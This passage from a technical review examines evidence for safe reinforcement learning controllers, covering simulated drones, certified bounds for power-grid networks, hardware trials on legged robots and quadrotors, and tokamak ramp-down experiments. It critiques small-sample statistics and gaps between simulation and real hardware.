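A simulated drone flew through 100 maps with gaps of varying width. Both versions used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

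| Reward | Success rate | Time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With V, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With V, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With V, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

At c = 0.5, the drone also spent 86% less time within 10 cm of a wall, but took 16% longer to clear the obstacle. Chance in the choice of maps cannot explain the gap between 82% and 99%, but chance in training could still contribute to it. The most cautious setting was faster than c = 1, which does not fit a simple trade-off between speed and safety. With one failure in 100 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence.

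The ordinary policy received no penalty for flying close to walls, so it could learn about danger only from collisions, which ended the episode and cut off further reward. A simple proximity penalty might have closed much of the gap. Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they did not compare C-STEP with other safe-learning methods. The two methods also used different amounts of simulation. With 100 points per simulated future, each C-STEP reward requires 15,000 predicted states, and a count of training steps does not include them.

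### Different uses of the same simulator

In their tests of SPiDR, As and colleagues varied how a learner uses simulated physics. All four methods learned only in simulation:

- Nominal training used one simulator with fixed parameters.
- Plain domain randomisation varied some of the parameters.
- SPiDR varied the same parameters and added a cost wherever the simulators disagreed.
- RAMU, a robust method by Queeney and Benosman, used the single nominal simulator but estimated future rewards and costs pessimistically.

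The researchers then tested the policies in simulators with conditions that training had not covered. They changed the length of the cart-pole's pole and of the walking robot's torso, the friction under a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and the damping and mass of a robot crossing a field of hazards. In the sixth task, they trained a race car's policy on a model without tyre forces and tested it on one with them.

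Over five training runs per method, nominal training and plain randomisation violated the safety constraint on all six tasks, while SPiDR met it on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the cart-pole and the three walking robots. Only SPiDR met the constraint on the race car. The training simulator's equations for that car omitted a physical effect, so no choice of parameters could have made the simulator correct.

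The comparison with RAMU is slightly uneven because RAMU was trained without randomisation. As and colleagues note that RAMU could be combined with randomisation, but they tested it only in its published form.

SPiDR's caution can reduce reward. In a cart-pole balancing task, one penalty weight met the constraint at every range of motor strength tested, but it lowered performance somewhat. The SPiDR paper describes the reward as competitive with the best achievable on the three walking robots and the race car, but makes no such claim about the other two tasks.

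In a further test, a cart-pole policy received only small greyscale images, while the training program calculated the disagreement penalty from the simulator's exact state. The policy stayed within its budget, and training took 33 minutes instead of 30.

### Exact worst cases in power grids

Test runs can miss the worst case. Work on power grids allows a stricter comparison, because researchers can calculate the largest amount by which a neural network's output could violate the grid's constraints. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading any generator or line. A trained neural network can predict the solution from the demand much faster than a solver can find it. Each prediction is a single decision, so errors don't build up over time as they do in a robot's run.

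*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) explains how to find a neural network's largest violation over a range of demands. In many networks, each unit outputs max(0, x), so it is either off or passes its input on unchanged. Once every unit's setting is fixed, the network is linear, so the search can be written as a mixed-integer linear program with a 0-or-1 variable for each setting. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of settings, about 10³⁰, but a solver can exclude most of them without trying them. The solution gives the size of the largest violation and the demand that causes it. If the solver stops early, the largest violation it has found is only a lower bound.

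Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, used this calculation to compare networks with and without physics in the loss. They used the DC version of the problem, a linear approximation that leaves out voltage limits. Their physics term penalises departures from the conditions that hold exactly at the cheapest permissible solution. These conditions include that supply equals demand, and that a limit can affect the price only if the solution has reached it.

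They drew 100,000 random demands for each of three grids, with 39, 118 and 162 buses (connection points). For 20% of the demands, they calculated the correct solution and used it for training or testing. They used another 50%, without solutions, only to evaluate the physics term. They report that the physics-informed networks can have smaller worst-case violations than conventional ones. The result depends on how the designer weights the terms of the loss, and the weights that minimise the average error may not minimise the worst violation.

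The experiment shows that the method needs less labelled data, which matters when labels are hard to obtain. Here they are fairly easy to obtain, since each one requires solving a linear program. A stronger baseline would have been an ordinary network trained on solutions for those 50,000 additional demands.

The full AC problem includes voltages and is nonlinear. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, add the worst-case violation to the loss because an ordinary penalty gives no formal guarantee. Solving a mixed-integer program at every training step had been too slow for large neural networks, so they use bound propagation, which passes a range of demands through the network layer by layer and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. On grids with 57 to 793 buses, they report substantially smaller worst-case violations than in baseline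 networks, and the first certified bounds for all operating limits on large AC grids. A certified bound can still lie above the permitted limit, in which case it shows how serious the violation could be.

They compared two designs that use the grid equations at different points:

- One network predicts the generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the state of the grid. If the solver converges, supply and demand balance exactly. But the solver works by iteration, so bound propagation cannot pass through it.
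- The other network predicts every voltage, and explicit formulas give the currents and powers. Bound propagation works on these formulas, and checking one line requires only the voltages at its two ends. However, prediction errors can leave supply and demand slightly out of balance, and Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the grid.

Enforcing the physics exactly in the solver therefore makes the safety limits harder to certify, but the design that is easier to certify satisfies the power balance only approximately.

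### The case for data alone

The first argument for leaving equations out of the learner is that they can introduce model bias. Recordings of a real race car reflect its tyre forces whether or not anyone has a formula for them. With plenty of data nearby, an equation can reduce accuracy, as Hoshino and Nakahira found with their simulated drifting car. Data-driven methods also apply more widely. PIPER needs a simulator that provides the arm's exact inertia, and Chandra and colleagues name highly deformable objects as an open problem. A constrained learner without equations needs only a signal that shows when the machine has broken a limit.

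Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, provide recent evidence that such a signal can be enough to control the average rate of violations. Each cost is 1 when the robot exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise, and C is approximately the share of steps with a violation. To keep C below a permitted rate d, the algorithm maximises

J − λ(C − d) − (β/2) max(0, C − d)²,

where J is the expected reward. The multiplier λ rises while C is above d and falls while it is below. An optional momentum term also raises λ when C is increasing, which dampens the swings around the limit.

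PPO-EAL was compared with plain PPO and three other constrained methods on four simulated tasks, with identical network architectures. The hardest task was making a four-legged robot walk within limits on joint angle, joint speed and torque. The table gives the share of time steps that broke each limit near the end of training.

| Method | Angle | Speed | Torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% | – |
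| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

PPO-EAL reduced violations by a factor of about four to ten without losing reward, and the older PPO-Lagrangian method also met all three limits. Physics-informed methods should therefore be compared with constrained learning methods like these. A comparison with plain PPO, such as the one for C-STEP, cannot show that physics was necessary, because a constraint in the learning algorithm might have been enough.

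The result is less reliable than the main table suggests. Ding and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and only two of the five policies met all three limits. Two clearly failed, and the fifth broke the angle limit in 1.2% of steps, which the paper counts as a minor deviation. The average over the five runs met all three limits, but a robot would run only one of these policies. The main table uses the default seed, which was one of the two that passed.

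The theory behind the method also requires β to be large enough, but the main experiments used a small value, and policies failed to meet some limits when the researchers increased it 50-fold or 100-fold. A policy that keeps its violation rate within the allowed limit may still commit violations often. At 50 control steps a second, an angle violation rate of 0.84% means one violation every 2.4 seconds on average. This robot's angle limit of 0.5 radians was stricter than its physical limit of 0.6, so a violation did not necessarily cause damage.

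### Where the physics sits

PPO-EAL has no physical equations in its policy or its loss, but it learns in Isaac Sim, a simulator that calculates the robot's motion from physics. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that its constraints are soft and that performance on a real robot depends heavily on the simulator's fidelity. The simulated control studies above therefore differ in where the physical equations enter, and none of them compares learning with physics to learning without it.

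| Study | Physics available to both sides | Extra physics on one side | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayal and colleagues, against C-SAC | Simulated dynamics | Equation residual in the loss | Share of safe runs |
| Chandra and colleagues | Simulator | Equation of motion in the policy's loss | None |
| Daubt and Redder | Simulator | Simulated futures in the reward | Success rate, time near walls |
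| As and colleagues, against plain randomisation | Randomised simulators | Disagreement between simulators in the cost | Expected cost |
| Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis | Solved power-flow problems | Optimality conditions in the loss | Largest possible violation |
| Ding and colleagues | Simulator | None | Average violation rate |

A purely data-driven learner would have to learn from the target system, without a simulator. The nearest example is constrained policy optimization, which often exceeded the cost limit in the Dejavu experiments.

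## Trials on robots

When researchers compare controllers in simulation, they choose how the test system differs from the training simulator. A physical robot also differs from the simulator in ways that nobody has listed, so hardware trials are the most direct test of a simulation-trained policy. But these trials are slow and risky, and many studies report 20 runs or fewer.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

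As et al. tested their method, SPiDR, on two machines. SPiDR penalises actions whose outcomes differ between simulators. All the policies learned only in simulation.

The first machine was a remote-controlled car. In each of five trials, it had to reach a fixed goal without hitting any of three round obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Each time step in contact with an obstacle added a penalty equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so ramming an obstacle carried a larger penalty than brushing against it. Each step outside the arena added a penalty of 1.

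The second robot was a four-legged Unitree Go1, which had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Extreme joint angles can make its legs hit each other, which can cause a fall or damage the hardware. A step therefore had a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. Each policy had ten trials with the same sequences of commands.

Plain domain randomisation kept the average cost within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within the budget in simulation and on both robots. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the policies from plain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm and got the same safety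 result.

On the Go1, RAMU, which estimates future rewards and costs pessimistically, followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of its trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. But RAMU again trained without randomisation, which As and colleagues suspect is the main reason it failed. These trials therefore do not show that pessimistic estimates are worse than SPiDR's penalty.

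As and colleagues also used trials on the real car to help choose SPiDR's penalty weight λ, testing values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. Lowering λ until the real cost is close to the budget leaves little margin, because a policy that ends just under its budget in five trials could exceed it in the next five.

### A quadrotor trained through its equations of motion

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) used a differentiable simulator to train a drone to fly between cylinders. Such a simulator computes how a small change in each network weight would alter the whole flight, so training can follow the exact gradient instead of estimating it by trial and error. The simulator treats the drone as a rigid body that accelerates under gravity and thrust and turns at exactly the commanded rate, without lag or air resistance.

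The cost of a step depends on the clearance s, the distance in metres from the drone's centre of mass to the nearest cylinder. Outside the cylinder it is roughly e^(−4s), so it rises to about 1 at the surface. Inside, it keeps rising towards a cap of 2. For a flight of T steps with costs c₁, …, c_T, the method computes

C = (1/20) ln[(e^(20c₁) + … + e^(20c_T))/T],

which is close to the largest single cost. In a flight of 300 steps with one step at cost 1 and the rest at 0, the ordinary average is 0.003 but C is 0.71, so a brief collision still counts.

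On 10,240 simulated routes with obstacles in the way, the policy always reached its goal, and the drone's centre entered a cylinder in 0.44% of flights. Tan and colleagues then ran the policy without further training in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with a real drone's flight software. Over 100 flights, the mean deepest incursion into a cylinder rose from 0.1 mm in the training simulator to 18.8 mm in Gazebo, and the worst was 97.1 mm. They attribute the increase to noise and the low-level controller's response, neither of which the training simulator modelled accurately.

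A physical drone flew a tenth of these routes with no incursion. It then flew a tighter course of 12 legs around four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m. It reached all 12 waypoints but went 8 cm inside a cylinder on one leg. The cylinders existed only in the policy's input, with physical objects as rough stand-ins, so an incursion did no damage.

The flights without an incursion still came close to the cylinders. Their average C was 0.836, and a flight with that score passes within about 4 cm of a cylinder. This distance is measured from the drone's centre of mass, so parts of the drone would have overlapped the cylinder unless the cylinder's radius already allowed for the drone's width. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles to add a margin.

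The score was also well above the training limit of 0.35. That limit applied to a value pooled over 256 random flights, which a single bad flight barely raises. With the published settings, one flight could go 45 cm into a cylinder without pushing the pooled value over the limit, if the other 255 stayed far from every obstacle.

A policy with an ordinary fixed penalty was safer than the constrained policy in the training conditions. It had no collisions on the 10,240 routes and kept at least 66 cm of clearance in 95% of flights, but its task cost was 45% higher. On a more crowded simulated course, it reached the goal in 58% of flights, compared with 99% for the constrained policy. The real flights used only the constrained policy.

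### Learned corrections to the equations of flight

Other drone researchers keep the rigid-body equations and train a network to predict the aerodynamic forces those equations leave out. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) traces this approach to Neural Lander (2019) and Neural-Swarm (2021), which constrain the network to be smooth and use that smoothness to prove that the controller is stable.

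Smoothness helps because the aerodynamic force can depend on the thrust meant to counteract it. If the drone needs a total force F and the correction is N(u) at thrust u, the controller must solve u = F − N(u). It can start with a guess for u and apply the formula repeatedly. If N changes by at most half a newton per newton of thrust, each repetition at least halves the error, and ten repetitions reduce it about a thousandfold. If N can change by more than one newton per newton of thrust, the error may grow.

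Neural-Fly extended this line of work to rapid learning in strong winds. Its successors include *Learn Structure, Adapt on the Fly* (2026), which applies learned corrections to drones that carry robot arms. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) uses a model that learns corrections to acceleration and turning rate during flight by reducing its error in predicting the next state. The model can therefore adapt to a particular drone and to outside disturbances without precise measurements beforehand.

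*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* deals with drones that fly close enough to disturb the air around one another. Its controller uses the slope of the learned correction to tilt the drone in anticipation of a disturbance. On the same hardware, it followed the route as accurately as a predictive controller with an unrestricted learned correction and used a twentieth of the computation, which matters on a small drone with a weak processor.

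Accurate tracking reduces the margin a robot needs to satisfy a safety constraint, although tracking alone does not satisfy it. If a drone never strays more than 10 cm from its planned route, the route can safely pass an obstacle with just over 10 cm between the obstacle and the drone's outer edge.

### Filters on legged robots

A barrier function for a whole humanoid is hard to find, so engineers often compute one for a simplified robot. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared a filter based on such a function with a learned filter on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The barrier filter treated the robot as a disc with a 40 cm radius that could change its velocity instantly. It builds on work that includes *CBF-RL* (2025), which applies barrier-function filters during training.

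FAITH trains one network on simulated experience to predict how far the robot will eventually intrude into a protected area after each possible action. A second network changes the proposed action as little as possible to keep the robot out. If every action leads to an intrusion, it favours the action with the smallest predicted intrusion. Neither network contains equations of motion.

In 4,096 simulated walks, the robot stayed out of the protected area in 80.37% of walks without a filter and 99.95% with FAITH. The barrier filter also reached 99.95% at a cautious setting, but earned 8% less reward than FAITH. At a looser setting, it matched FAITH's reward but failed in about 12 walks, compared with two for FAITH. When the robot was also pushed, FAITH's safety rate was 85.45% and the best barrier filter's was 84.52%, a difference that could be due to chance.

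Under the learned controller, a real G1 robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the protected boxes after a strong one. Falling did not count as unsafe because the constraint covered a person's safety, not the robot's. Zhang and colleagues call these demonstrations qualitative and report no failure rate for the hardware.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the decision rather than the physics. Its filter for the four-legged Unitree Go2 changes only where the feet should land. The filter simulates the next five footsteps in a full physics simulator three times a second. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 alternative sequences of footholds in each of three rounds. Meanwhile, the walking policy continues to run 50 times a second.

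In simulated clutter, this filter led to fewer contacts with obstacles than barrier and reachability filters based on a simplified model of the robot. Shirwatkar and colleagues also report substantially fewer violations on the real Go2. In simulation, contacts still occurred in about 30 time steps on average. One possible cause is that the policy misses the foot targets after the filter moves them to safe places. The filter also needs the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

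Barrier filters have also run on hardware. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes experiments on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. The experiments tested balancing on one leg, keeping both hands within a permitted space, and avoiding obstacles while a person steers the robot remotely.

A filter can also protect a robot that is still learning. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier version of their safety layer made it possible to fine-tune policies on a real air-hockey robot. Their own version leaves an action unchanged if it leads away from a limit. They tested it only in simulation, and its guarantee assumes a perfect model.

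### How much a few clean runs show

The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 26% after ten runs without a failure, and 45% after five.

The table shows the same calculation for several trials. In one, from *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm pulled a peg out of a hole. In another, from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled Jackal robot drove among obstacles.

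| Trial | What counts as a failure | Failures | 95% upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1, one SPiDR policy | A fall | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Quadrotor, routes from the simulator | Entering a cylinder | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Quadrotor, tight course | Entering a cylinder on one leg | 1 of 12 | 34% |
| Robot arm | Failing to remove the peg | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| Jackal | A collision | 40 of 500 | 10% |

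These limits assume independent runs. The 12 legs of the quadrotor's course were parts of one continuous circuit, so they contain less information than 12 separate flights.

The results from As and colleagues probably come from more than ten runs. They trained five policies for each setting, and RAMU's 12% is consistent with six successes in 50 trials. If SPiDR's five policies also completed 50 trials between them without a fall, the upper limit on their average fall rate is 5.8%. The limit for any one of those policies, with ten trials each, is still 26%.

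A short test can easily miss a problem. In the Jackal trials, He and colleagues found a collision rate of 8%. At that rate, a robot has a 66% chance of completing five runs without a collision and a 43% chance of completing ten.

Small trials can reveal large differences, such as the one between SPiDR and RAMU on the Go1, but not small ones. If one policy fails in 1% of runs and another in 5%, ten runs of each will produce no failures more than half the time.

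More runs would give a tighter limit but also more chances for damage. Tangri and Calliess object that such trials let a policy whose safety is in doubt control the robot.

### Test conditions, sensors and average costs

A failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. As and colleagues started the race car from roughly the same place every time, with the same goal and obstacles, so the five trials were close to five repetitions of one run. The robot arm's peg had a shape used in training. The quadrotor had no incursions on the ten routes taken from the simulator test but had one on the tighter course.

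State measurements can also be better in the laboratory than in later use. The race car and the quadrotor relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the machine. Tan and colleagues chose this set-up to separate safe control from estimating the quadrotor's position. At the quadrotor's top planned speed of 1 m/s, a 50-millisecond delay would make the position estimate wrong by 5 cm, which is more than the closest clearance in a typical real flight.

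The Go1's safety constraint does not have this weakness, because sensors in the robot's joints measure their angles. That is partly why As and colleagues chose it. But an easily measured constraint may not cover the most serious danger, and this one did not include falls.

SPiDR's constraint limits only the expected total cost, so the car may still have touched obstacles. The cost of each step in contact is kinetic energy, so four steps of contact at half speed add as much to the total as one at full speed.

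Tan and colleagues tested how well a total cost identifies collisions by comparing simulated flights that hit a cylinder with flights that did not. The colliding flight had the higher total cost in about 70% of pairs, only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. With C, which emphasises the worst moments, the figure was 99.8%.

Simulated tests by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. A method that limits the average cost had the lowest average, 1.17, but collided in 4.0% of runs. Their own method, which limits the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, had a higher overall average, 1.52, but collided in 1.7% of runs. Results varied widely between training runs, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the quadrotor comparison.

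Averages can hide violations in individual runs, even when researchers measure the right quantity. The robot arm's peak force averaged 25.65 N over 20 runs. If the part could withstand only 30 N, several runs might have damaged it even though the average was below that limit.

### What hardware shows that simulation cannot

He and colleagues checked their policy with a formal method, both in simulation and on a real robot. For each state on the robot's path, they calculated every action the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine of these actions for one control interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. The share of states counted as safe was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the real robot, while the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%.

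The check did not detect the increase in collisions because it covers only one control interval at a time and assumes that the robot carries out each command exactly. He and colleagues attribute the robot's poorer performance to sensor noise and actuator delays. They interpret the stable safety rate as evidence that the margins carried over to the robot, but the extra collisions show that those margins were not enough.

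Even a successful method can perform much worse on a real robot than in simulation. *UniBYD* (2025), which trains robot hands to handle objects, reports success rates above 95% in simulation and an average of 62% on the real robot. The paper calls the policy inherently safe because a training penalty keeps its actions within the joint limits, but such a penalty is only a soft constraint.

A task can also be harder in simulation than on the robot. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) randomised its simulators so heavily that its policies often had higher success rates on the robot than in simulation. Several competing methods did well in simulation but did not transfer reliably, so simulated success rates did not predict which method would work best on the robot.

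Trials on hardware also test all the parts of a system together. On the G1, the laser scanner updates 10 times a second, the learned controller runs 50 times and the motor controller 1,000 times. The learned controller may therefore act on a scan that is a tenth of a second old, during which a person walking at 1 m/s moves 10 cm. A simulator can include this delay only if its designer knows about it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how delays and scanner noise affected safety.

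The cause of a failure is harder to find on hardware than in simulation. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a robot's sensors record only a partial and noisy trace, and that some failures are irreversible. In simulation, an engineer can repeat a failed run exactly and change one parameter at a time. After the quadrotor's 8 cm incursion, for example, the engineer could add a delay or sensor noise to the simulator and see which reproduces the incursion.

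## Experiments on fusion machines and in buildings

Real data are scarcer on fusion machines and in buildings than in robotics. Robot trials are slow, but a team can often run another one the same day. A fusion experiment lasts seconds and machine time is limited, while a heating controller can be tested during only one winter a year. Known equations should be especially useful in these settings because they can make up for missing data. The fusion evidence comes from a small number of closely analysed experiments. Buildings have had more than 200 field tests, but many lack a reliable comparison.

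### Why shutting down a fusion plasma is risky

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses strong magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. An electric current through the plasma helps confine it. In each experiment, called a shot, operators ramp this current up, hold it steady and ramp it down.

If the plasma comes too close to a stability limit, or a control fault occurs, the shot can end in a disruption, which Rea (2026) describes as the final loss of control. A disruption at high current and energy can damage the machine, so operators try to remove most of the current and energy before the plasma ends.

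The ramp-down itself pushes the plasma towards several limits at once, as Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, explain. One limit concerns the density, through the Greenwald fraction

f = πa²n/I,

where n is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is the plasma's minor radius (half its width) in metres, and I is the current in millions of amperes. The limit lies at about f = 1. Halving the current doubles f unless the density falls too, and particles leave the plasma slowly. Operators can shrink the plasma to lower f, but doing so quickly can cause other instabilities. A vertically stretched plasma can also drift up or down into the wall, which is called a vertical displacement event.

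At JET, a European tokamak, most disruptions in a record-breaking campaign occurred in this final phase. In one type of shot, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

### A plasma model with physics in most of its terms

Wang and colleagues worked on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Ramp-downs are hard to simulate because many quantities change quickly and some have no good physical model. The researchers therefore built a neural state-space model, a hybrid of known equations and learned terms. In slightly simplified notation, its energy equation is

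dW/dt = −W/τ + I²N₁ − nVN₂ + P.

W is the plasma's thermal energy, τ is the energy confinement time, V is the volume, and P is the external heating power. The equation tracks the energy entering and leaving the plasma. Two network outputs, N₁ and N₂, supply the unknown quantities. N₁ determines how strongly the current heats the plasma, and N₂ determines how much power the plasma radiates. A similar equation tracks the number of particles.

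The confinement time, τ, is roughly how long the plasma would keep its heat if all heating stopped. TCV's high-performance shots start the ramp-down with about 12.5 kJ of energy and 1.1 MW of beam heating, which implies that τ is about 11 milliseconds if the other terms are small. To calculate τ, the model evaluates a power law in the current, density, heating power and shape, with exponents fitted to data, and multiplies the result by a network's output. This output must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so the network can correct the power law by at most 25%.

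A further factor applies in H-mode, a regime of better confinement that the plasma can suddenly lose. Wang and colleagues found that including this factor explicitly improved predictions when data were scarce, although a network could in principle have learned its effect. Standard formulas then convert the model's state into quantities such as the Greenwald fraction. The model has no formula for the growth rate of the vertical instability, so a network alone predicts it.

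The researchers trained the model on 311 past ramp-downs and validated it on 131 others. Only five shots came close to the high-performance regime they wanted to control, and all five had incomplete ramp-downs. They then refitted the confinement laws to 44 low-current shots and held none of them out for testing. On the validation shots, most predictions stayed within tens of percent of the measurements over a whole ramp-down, but the worst 5% could be far off.

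Earlier models without physical structure used thousands of shots, but they described other tokamaks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the physical structure reduced the need for data.

### What "robust" meant

The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, as Curcio and colleagues did for their cart-pole and quadrotor. The policy's only input is time, so training produces a fixed schedule for the current, the plasma's shape and the beam heating. Operators program this schedule into TCV's existing control system. The reward favours reaching 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kJ as quickly as possible.

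Each simulated ramp-down uses a different version of the plasma, as in domain randomisation. The standard deviation is 50% for the radiated power and 7.5% for the confinement times, and half of the runs start in H-mode. Wang and colleagues derived some of these ranges from the model's past errors or records of control errors. They chose others ad hoc, including the range for the heating power below which the plasma loses H-mode.

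Requiring every simulated ramp-down to respect every limit would have made the schedules very slow. The reward therefore penalises a violation only if its probability across the simulations exceeds 5%. The penalty for crossing a serious limit, such as a Greenwald fraction of 1.0, is 50 times the penalty for crossing a milder one, such as 0.8.

Wang and colleagues describe the resulting trajectories as avoiding instability limits "with high probability", but the 5% is not a probability of disruption. As written, the reward is calculated separately for each limit and each moment. If a different 4% of the simulated ramp-downs broke a given limit at each of ten moments, 40% would break it at some point without penalty. The percentage also depends on the assumed ranges, some of which were guesses. As the paper acknowledges, some of the limited quantities correlate only weakly with disruptions,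 so a plasma can cross a limit without disrupting, or disrupt without crossing one.

### Nine shots on TCV

The table lists the nine shots of the experiment after two earlier ones with an unoptimised schedule.

| Shot | Starting current | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 (unoptimised) | 140 kA | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | 140 kA | Reached the goal, then disrupted; position control was poor because of an old software fault |
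| 81741, 81745 | 140 kA | Used to find and fix the fault |
| 81751 | 140 kA | Vertical displacement event |
| 81830 | 140 kA | Ended at low current and energy |
| 82875, 82876 | 140 kA | Ended below 40 kA |
| 82877, 82878 | 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA |

In shot 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, and the growth rate of the vertical instability rose about tenfold. The training simulations had not included errors in this gap. After Wang and colleagues added random gap errors, the algorithm found a schedule that shrank the plasma less and so probably kept it close enough to the outer wall for the wall to stabilise it. Shot 82875 had similar gap errors, but the growth rate barely changed. Randomisation therefore worked against this error, but the researchers learned that the error mattered only after a shot had failed.

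The researchers also retrained the model and the schedule between experimental days, which took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. The later schedules were faster and safer. The original schedule held the current constant at first so that the density could fall, while the schedule for shot 82876 lowered the current immediately without reaching the density limit.

Wang and colleagues tested the improvement by comparing the experiment with the five earlier high-performance shots. Without the two shots used for the software fault, the p-value was 0.0025 for the energy at the end of the plasma and 0.024 for the current. With those two shots included, the result for the current was no longer significant (p = 0.12). The lowest p-value possible in a two-sided test on groups of five and seven is 0.0025, so every optimised shot, even the one with the vertical displacement event, apparently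 ended with less energy than every earlier shot.

The comparison has no randomised control, and Wang and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small and conditions, such as the state of the wall, drift over time. The last five shots all succeeded, but five successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Those shots also used at least three different schedules, so no schedule succeeded more than a few times.

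The two shots at 170 kA tested whether the model could extrapolate. This scenario has about 20% more current, and TCV had no ramp-down data for it. The researchers recorded their predictions before the shots. Shot 82878 mostly stayed within the predicted range, although the plasma's shape was hard to control and it lost H-mode earlier than expected. In shot 82877, part of the beam heating failed and the plasma had a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the nested magnetic surfaces. The model included neither event. The plasma left the predicted range but did not disrupt, which Wang and colleagues call fortunate.

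They also note that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. The fast hybrid model may therefore have contributed more than reinforcement learning did.

### Learning from equations or from records alone

DeepMind's 2022 controller relied more heavily on physics. Its policy learned to control the plasma's shape in a physics-based simulator and then ran directly on the same machine, TCV. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first use of reinforcement learning on a tokamak. Physical equations suit this task because researchers understand the motion of the plasma's boundary comparatively well. They understand heat and particle losses during a ramp-down less well, so Wang and colleagues needed learned terms.

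Sonker and colleagues wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. Earlier work suggested that purely physical models might not be accurate enough, so instead of a physics simulator they used 25 neural networks trained on about 18,000 past shots of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Each training run for the controller used one of these networks as the simulator. Like SPiDR's theory, this approach assumes that the real dynamics lie within the range that the simulators cover.

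In simulation, the policy followed the target rotation well. On DIII-D, it adjusted the beams and the gas supply in a physically sensible way when the target changed, but the rotation remained consistently off target. The rotation also jumped near the plasma's core for reasons the researchers could not determine.

The paper attributes much of the difference to measurements. The training data contained smooth profiles that a program had reconstructed after each shot, while the policy on the machine received noisy real-time estimates. The simulator also left out actuator delays. DIII-D itself had changed over the decade or more of records, so the same commands no longer produce the same plasmas. More data therefore did not remove the sim-to-real gap.

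The study doesn't show whether building in physics would have helped. The DIII-D policy had about 58 times as many training shots as the TCV model, but it controlled a different quantity on a different machine, and it used live profile estimates for feedback, which the TCV schedules did not.

### PACMAN: mostly data, with fixed limits

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is a software framework from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory that lets several learned models work together on DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes its design and five experiments. The software collects measurements, runs the models, lets controllers turn the predictions into commands, and checks the commands before sending them on. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that one cycle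 typically takes about 20 milliseconds, whereas a human operator needs seconds.

| Experiment | Where the model comes from | How it leads to a command | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of pressure and heat barriers | Reinforcement learning in RAPTOR, a physics simulator | The network sets the heating powers | 50 ms |
| Avoiding tearing modes | Recorded shots | Threshold rules redirect microwave beams; a physics code calculates the angles | Under 10 ms |
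| Predicting energy bursts at the edge | More than ten years of experiments | A separate controller receives the risk estimate | 2 ms |
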